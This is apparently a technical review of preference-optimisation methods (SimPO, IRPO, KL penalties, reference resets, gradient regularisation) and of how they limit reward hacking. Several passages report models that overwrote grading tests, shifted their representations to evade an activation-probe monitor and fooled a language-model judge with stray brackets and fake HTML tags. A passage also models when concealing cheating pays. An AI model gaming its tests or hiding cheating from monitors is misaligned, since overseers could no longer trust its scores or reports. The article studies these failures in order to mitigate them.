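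The labels are another weakness. GPT-4 looked for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, which researchers already knew to be common forms of hacking. In the energy-loss study, Miao and colleagues had two annotators check 200 dialogue answers, and they agreed with GPT-4 in 97.5% of cases. This shows that GPT-4 applied the list well, but the annotators used the same descriptions of hacking, so they didn't test whether the list was complete. A fluent answer that flatters the user or invents a source could pass as normal. For summaries, the labels came from InfoRM's outliers, and the annotators agreed with 95% of them.

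The listed faults also make text look odd, so they would be expected to produce outliers. It is less clear whether subtler hacks also produce outliers. The IBL experiments had no gold reward, which could have revealed high-scoring answers close to the centre that were actually worse.

### Can a policy hack without becoming an outlier?

No one appears to have tested this directly on IBL, but related experiments give reasons for concern. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far the answers of DPO-trained policies lay from preference data in a reward model's hidden states. Policies with a higher β wrote answers closer to the centre of that data, yet several reward models disagreed more about the quality of those answers. Closeness in latent space therefore did not make the reward more reliable. IBL might do better, since the study used cosine distance and no bottleneck, and disagreement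 between reward models is not the same as error.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They reduced the reward whenever a probe on the model's activations detected cheating. The model still learned to cheat in most runs. It first learned forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start, and its representations later shifted so that the probe detected less of the cheating. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the representations did not shift, but the model still learned to cheat in some runs.

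These two kinds of evasion affect the latent penalties differently. InfoRM stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy cannot change how InfoRM represents a given text, but it can still find hacked answers that InfoRM places near the centre. EPPO measures the policy itself, so the policy can evade it in either way. Llama-type models rescale the last layer's output before computing token probabilities, so a policy could in principle change its energy without changing its answers.

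High accuracy at the start of training gives little protection against reward hacking. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors. These prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, probably because random errors, unlike those of a fixed reward model, have no pattern for the policy to exploit.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of the incentive to conceal cheating. When detected cheating loses its reward, concealed cheating is better than open cheating if concealment lowers the chance of detection by more than its cost, measured as a share of the reward. If a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, concealment is better whenever it costs less than half the reward. Removing the reward for cheating creates no such incentive. InfoRM's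 bottleneck is closer to that remedy because it tries to correct the reward, while IBL and EPPO leave the faulty reward in place and penalise its symptoms.

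## Can the KL constraint be dropped or replaced?

Developers can drop the explicit KL constraint, but something else then has to limit the policy. SimPO, a DPO variant that uses no reference model, relies instead on a small learning rate and a fixed dataset. Other methods update the reference model during training, gradually reduce the KL penalty, or steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. Some of these outperform a fixed KL penalty on small models. Using no penalty or substitute can work when a program checks the answers, but it has failed badly when a language model scores them.

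### SimPO's loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by β. The loss for a preference pair is

−log σ(β log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − β log π(y_l | x)/|y_l| − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a fixed margin. No term depends on a reference model.

The averaging matters because long answers have low total probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −1.0, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −200 and −120, so a reward based on totals would score the chosen answer 80 nats lower, although its tokens are typically more probable. A reward based on averages would score it 0.2 nats per token higher.

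With the margin γ, the argument of σ reaches zero only when the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set amount. For the Mistral base model's settings, β = 2 and γ = 1.6, that lead is 0.8 nats per token, which makes the chosen answer's typical token 2.2 times as probable as the rejected answer's. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows further, so γ does not set a stopping point as IPO's target does.

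Removing the reference model changes DPO's loss less than it might seem, because the reference model contributes only one fixed number per pair. SimPO instead uses a single constant, γ, for all pairs. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, measured DPO's number on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that it stayed within a narrow range. But they measured batch averages, which can hide large differences between pairs.

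### Does SimPO's gain come from dropping the reference?

Meng and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts and tuned the learning rate and β for both DPO and SimPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | DPO | SimPO | SimPO without length normalisation | SimPO with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
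| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | – | – |

SimPO led in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The hyperparameter search covered 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO, which may have helped SimPO a little.

Another of their experiments suggests that SimPO's advantage over DPO sometimes comes mostly from length normalisation rather than from dropping the reference model. They added length normalisation to DPO and kept its reference model. This raised the win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on the Mistral base model, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The chosen answers were often longer than the rejected ones in the base model's dataset, while the lengths were similar in the Instruct model's, so normalisation probably helped the base model by removing a length bias.

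Meng and colleagues removed the reference model for a different reason. DPO rewards a change in probability relative to the reference, but a finished model generates text from its own probabilities. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had a lower average log probability than the rejected one. SimPO's design removes this mismatch, but better ranking does not guarantee better answers. When the team raised the target margin γ, ranking accuracy kept improving, while the win rate rose and then fell.

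### What holds the policy back

SimPO has no KL term, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know. They train for only one epoch. On held-out chosen answers, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where the model reaches a low loss but produces degenerate text, though they saw no collapse in well-tuned runs.

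The learning rate does much of the work that β does in DPO. After users reported that the released Llama model had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | School mathematics | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
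| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the chat benchmark score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by nearly 20. Choosing by win rate alone would have selected the damaged model. On Gemma-2-9B, a rate of 10⁻⁶ did almost no harm, so knowing a safe learning rate for one model is little help in choosing one for another.

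A reference model does not reliably prevent this damage either. In the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment, the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO, which uses a reference model, and to 50.7% with SimPO, which does not. On the Llama base model, SimPO lowered the score further than DPO did, from 46.3% to 31.5% rather than 38.7%. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers to a later version of SimPO recovered 8 points in mathematics but reduced the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

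SimPO needed a lower learning rate than DPO when Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. At 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin they tried, and larger margins made it worse. It did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Ferrao and colleagues also trained feature adapters with SimPO to the point of incoherence, though an adapter that edits internal features is very different from ordinary fine-tuning. Restoring a constraint can help slightly. GANPO's latent penalty raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

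### The same objective in reinforcement learning

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which limits what the policy can exploit. To see what happens without that limit, Çağatan and Akgün derived SimPO's core from a reinforcement learning objective with an entropy bonus:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + β · entropy of π(· | x).

The derivation follows the same steps as for DPO, and the reward becomes β log π(y | x). Length normalisation and the margin do not follow from it, and Çağatan and Akgün treat them as practical additions. The entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference gives every possible text, including nonsense, the same probability.

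They then trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summaries with a learned reward model, using either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus. Training with the KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, every model they trained at that rate over-optimised, whatever the coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model ended no better than it started, even at half that rate.

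A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and its answers become less likely under the reference model, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the answers become less likely under the policy itself. The bonus therefore rewards randomness and doesn't pull the policy back towards the reference model. Turning the bonus into an entropy penalty stopped the over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

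The result is stronger evidence against replacing KL with an entropy bonus than against dropping KL. For the 1-billion-parameter model at the low learning rate, a coefficient of zero worked about as well as any entropy bonus, so the learning rate was again the effective constraint. Each configuration ran only once, on one task, which leaves the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model unexplained.

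### If the reference model is weak

A KL constraint also ties the policy to the reference model's faults. On the Mistral base model, Meng and colleagues got better win rates with smaller values of β, even though the KL divergence was larger, and they suggest that a strict constraint is unhelpful when the reference is weak. Liu, Liu and Cohan's results support this, since the best β for Mistral was much larger when they used a stronger reference model.

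Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, try to get a better reference policy from the preference data. They imagine that a "winning policy" π_w generated the chosen answers and a "losing policy" π_l generated the rejected ones. Their objective penalises KL divergence from π_w and subtracts β log π_l(y | x) from the reward. Nobody can compute either policy's probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratio π_w/π_l, which a discriminator trained to tell chosen from rejected answers can estimate. If d(y) is the discriminator's probability that y is a chosen answer, the ratio is d/(1 − d).

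The resulting loss is SimPO's with a margin that varies by pair:

γ(pair) = β {log [d(y_w)/(1 − d(y_w))] − log [d(y_l)/(1 − d(y_l))]}.

If the discriminator scores the chosen answer at 80% and the rejected answer at 30%, the margin is 2.2β. If it gives both the same score, the margin is zero. Developers no longer have to tune γ, but they have to train a second model.

The anchor constrains the policy less than its name suggests. Solving the objective gives a policy proportional to (π_w/π_l) exp(r/β), so it stays close to a ratio of two distributions rather than to the winning policy, π_w. Nonsense that neither policy would write can have a ratio near 1, as an ordinary answer can. A KL penalty towards π_w alone would rule out such text.

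Jang and colleagues used the same models and data as the SimPO experiments, plus a version of the Llama data ranked by a stronger reward model. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate.

| | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.0 / 37.4 | 43.5 / 38.6 | 40.0 / 45.3 | 41.3 / 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger ranking | 46.6 / 46.0 | 50.7 / 45.7 | 48.3 / 51.2 | 52.3 / 44.0 |
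| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 / 13.6 | 21.8 / 21.6 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 17.8 / 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.4 / 22.7 | 32.8 / 33.8 | 28.1 / 38.1 | 28.0 / 29.4 |

The abstract's gain of up to 15.4 points is in raw win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The length-controlled gain over DPO there is 2.7 points, so much of the raw gain comes from longer answers. With length controlled, the length-normalised version of IRPO beat DPO by 2.3 to 5.7 points and beat SimPO in one setting out of four. That is a reasonable result for a method with one less hyperparameter to tune, but it doesn't show that a weak reference was DPO's problem, because IRPO changes the reward and the margin as well as the anchor.

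### Moving the reference, or letting the penalty fade

Another way to handle a weak reference model is to replace it as the policy improves. With reference resets, the KL penalty is measured from a recent copy of the policy, which is updated every few hundred or thousand steps. The policy can then move as far in each stage as it did in the last, so its total distance from the original model has no fixed limit.

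In theory, this only weakens the constraint. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so the optimal policy after i completed stages is the same as with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/i. In the earlier example with three answers, two stages at β = 1 give exactly the optimum for β = 0.5.

In practice, the route made a difference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four models on the Reddit summaries with GRPO and a learned reward. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data and judged the results against the dataset's own summaries:

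| | Fine-tuned model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's scores by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no difference for the fourth. On the smaller Pythia model, no fixed value of β matched them, and neither did lowering β whenever the reward stopped rising. Resets did little for DPO, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to optimise against.

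A simpler option is to raise the KL coefficient early in training and then let it decay to zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Pairs* with GraphDPO, which samples eight answers per prompt, groups them by how well they pass an automatic check, and compares each answer with all the worse ones. Without using reference solutions, GraphDPO scored 92.4% on GSM8K and 72.9% on programming problems, compared with 87.1% and 68.4% for DPO.

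This is weak support for dropping the constraint, because GraphDPO still scores every answer by β times its log ratio to the reference model. That implicit constraint remains after the explicit one is removed. The explicit term may also have had little effect. Its printed formula adds the average log ratio of sampled tokens to the loss. This is essentially the k1 estimator used as a loss term, and its gradient averages to about zero. If the code follows the formula, the term that the schedule fades out added mostly noise to the gradient.

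### Flat peaks instead of short distances

Ackermann and colleagues explain the success of resets by the shape of the reward around the policy, and they build a replacement for the KL penalty on that explanation. They argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change of formatting sends the proxy reward up or down. Training that prefers flat peaks should avoid them. The argument has three steps:

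1. Penalising the squared size of the gradient steers training towards parameters around which the average proxy reward changes slowly.
2. If the reward changes slowly around the parameters, it also changes slowly between similar answers.
3. Similar answers have similar true quality, so a proxy that gives two similar answers very different rewards must be wrong about them.

The third step comes with a bound. Let S be the share of the policy's answer pairs that are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, and let the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most L. If K is larger than L, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

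2 [σ(K) − σ(L)]² · S.

With K = 3, L = 0.5 and S = 10%, the excess is at least 0.02. This lower bound is small compared with the loss of a coin flip, which is 0.69.

The proof relies on assumptions that text does not meet. It treats an answer as a point in continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread, and it requires a proxy reward that varies smoothly. Measuring similarity also requires a distance, which is hard to define for text. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using distances between hidden states. They concede that in mathematics the true reward may jump from zero to one at a single correct answer.

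A more serious gap in the argument is that, although sharp peaks in the reward imply errors, flatter regions can be wrong too. For example, if a reward model gives slightly more reward for each extra sentence, the reward rises gradually with length, and nothing in the proof prevents the policy from padding its responses. The researchers name this risk but did not see it in their experiments.

### One extra gradient

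Computing the gradient of a squared gradient exactly is expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with a finite difference. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which here is the negative of the average proxy reward. They shift the parameters by a small multiple ε of g, compute the gradient g′ at the shifted point, return to the original parameters and take a step against

g + (λ/2) · (g′ − g)/ε,

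where λ sets the strength of the penalty (γ in the paper). On a flat stretch, g′ is almost equal to g and the second term vanishes. Where the loss curves sharply, the two differ and the term is large. For a peak with curvature 1, a parameter 0.1 away from the top has a gradient of 0.1. With curvature 100, the gradient is 10 and the squared penalty is 10,000 times larger.

The method needs no reference model. It reuses the answers already sampled for g, so it adds little computation. In one mathematics experiment, it increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating answers took 7.4 seconds.

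### How it compared with KL

Ackermann and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on three kinds of reward and tuned the strength of each regulariser. The figures are win rates against reference answers for the instruction-following task and the share of test problems solved for school mathematics.

| Task and reward | Model | No regulariser | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
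| Instructions, learned reward | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, learned reward | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, learned reward | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
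| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation came first in every row. It led the next-best method by 1 to 6 points on instructions, 3 to 4 with the rule-based reward and 12 to 17 with the judge reward. The judge-reward results are the most convincing because a separate check of the final answer measured true accuracy. On instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training preferences and judged the results, so a policy that learned that model's preferences would have scored well.

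The researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment with three separately trained starting models and reward models. Gradient regularisation did clearly better when the reward model was weaker, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. This fits the claim that gradient regularisation works by limiting reward hacking, since an accurate reward model leaves less to exploit.

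The gradient also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the runs with resets, the gradient rose at the start of each stage and then fell, and the reward model's error on the policy's own answers fell with it. In the unregularised judge runs, the gradient grew as true accuracy began to collapse. Both findings are correlations, and the largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters.

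### Sharpness-aware training for DPO

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related idea to offline training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original point. The finite-difference update above reduces to almost the same update when λ = 2ε.

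They target likelihood displacement, which they trace to the updates that push rejected answers down. A one-parameter example shows the mechanism. Ordinary training on a curved loss shrinks an error by multiplying it by 1 − c at each step, where c is the curvature times the learning rate. An update with the opposite sign multiplies the error by 1 + c. After ten steps, the error has grown 2.6-fold at c = 0.1 and 58-fold at c = 0.5, so the most sharply curved directions soon dominate. Before each update, SAM shifts the parameter back towards a smaller error, which weakens the update most where the curvature is highest.

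Full SAM needs a second gradient for the whole model. Luo and colleagues' version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, which adds negligible overhead. It consistently improved DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT, and also works with other DPO variants. It supplements DPO's constraint rather than replacing it, because the loss still contains the reference model. Better scores alone do not show that quality holds up under longer training or a smaller β.

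### Why some recent recipes leave KL out

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. The reason for removing it is that it slows learning and may bring no benefit. The table above supports this for mathematics. With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. Small values of β also worked better in experiments by Shah and colleagues when a program checked the answers.

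The main argument for keeping the policy close to the reference model is that a learned reward model can become less accurate on unfamiliar text as the policy moves away. This argument does not apply when the reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, because the program is equally accurate however far the policy has moved.

The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics runs isolate this difference well because the model and problems stayed the same and mainly the source of the correctness reward changed. Without a regulariser, the model solved 72.9% of problems when a rule checked its answers but 1.9% when a language model judged them, even though the judge could see the correct answer. Adding a KL penalty raised the 1.9% to 55.5%. In runs with a smaller model, the policy had learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags.

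Rule-based rewards also have weaknesses. The reward in these experiments gave credit for correct formatting as well, and the unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter model optimised that easier part at the expense of accuracy. On harder competition problems, an unregularised 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the most difficult fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while the score with gradient regularisation rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. A program can also check the wrong thing. For example, Wong and colleagues trained a model that learned to overwrite the tests used to grade it.
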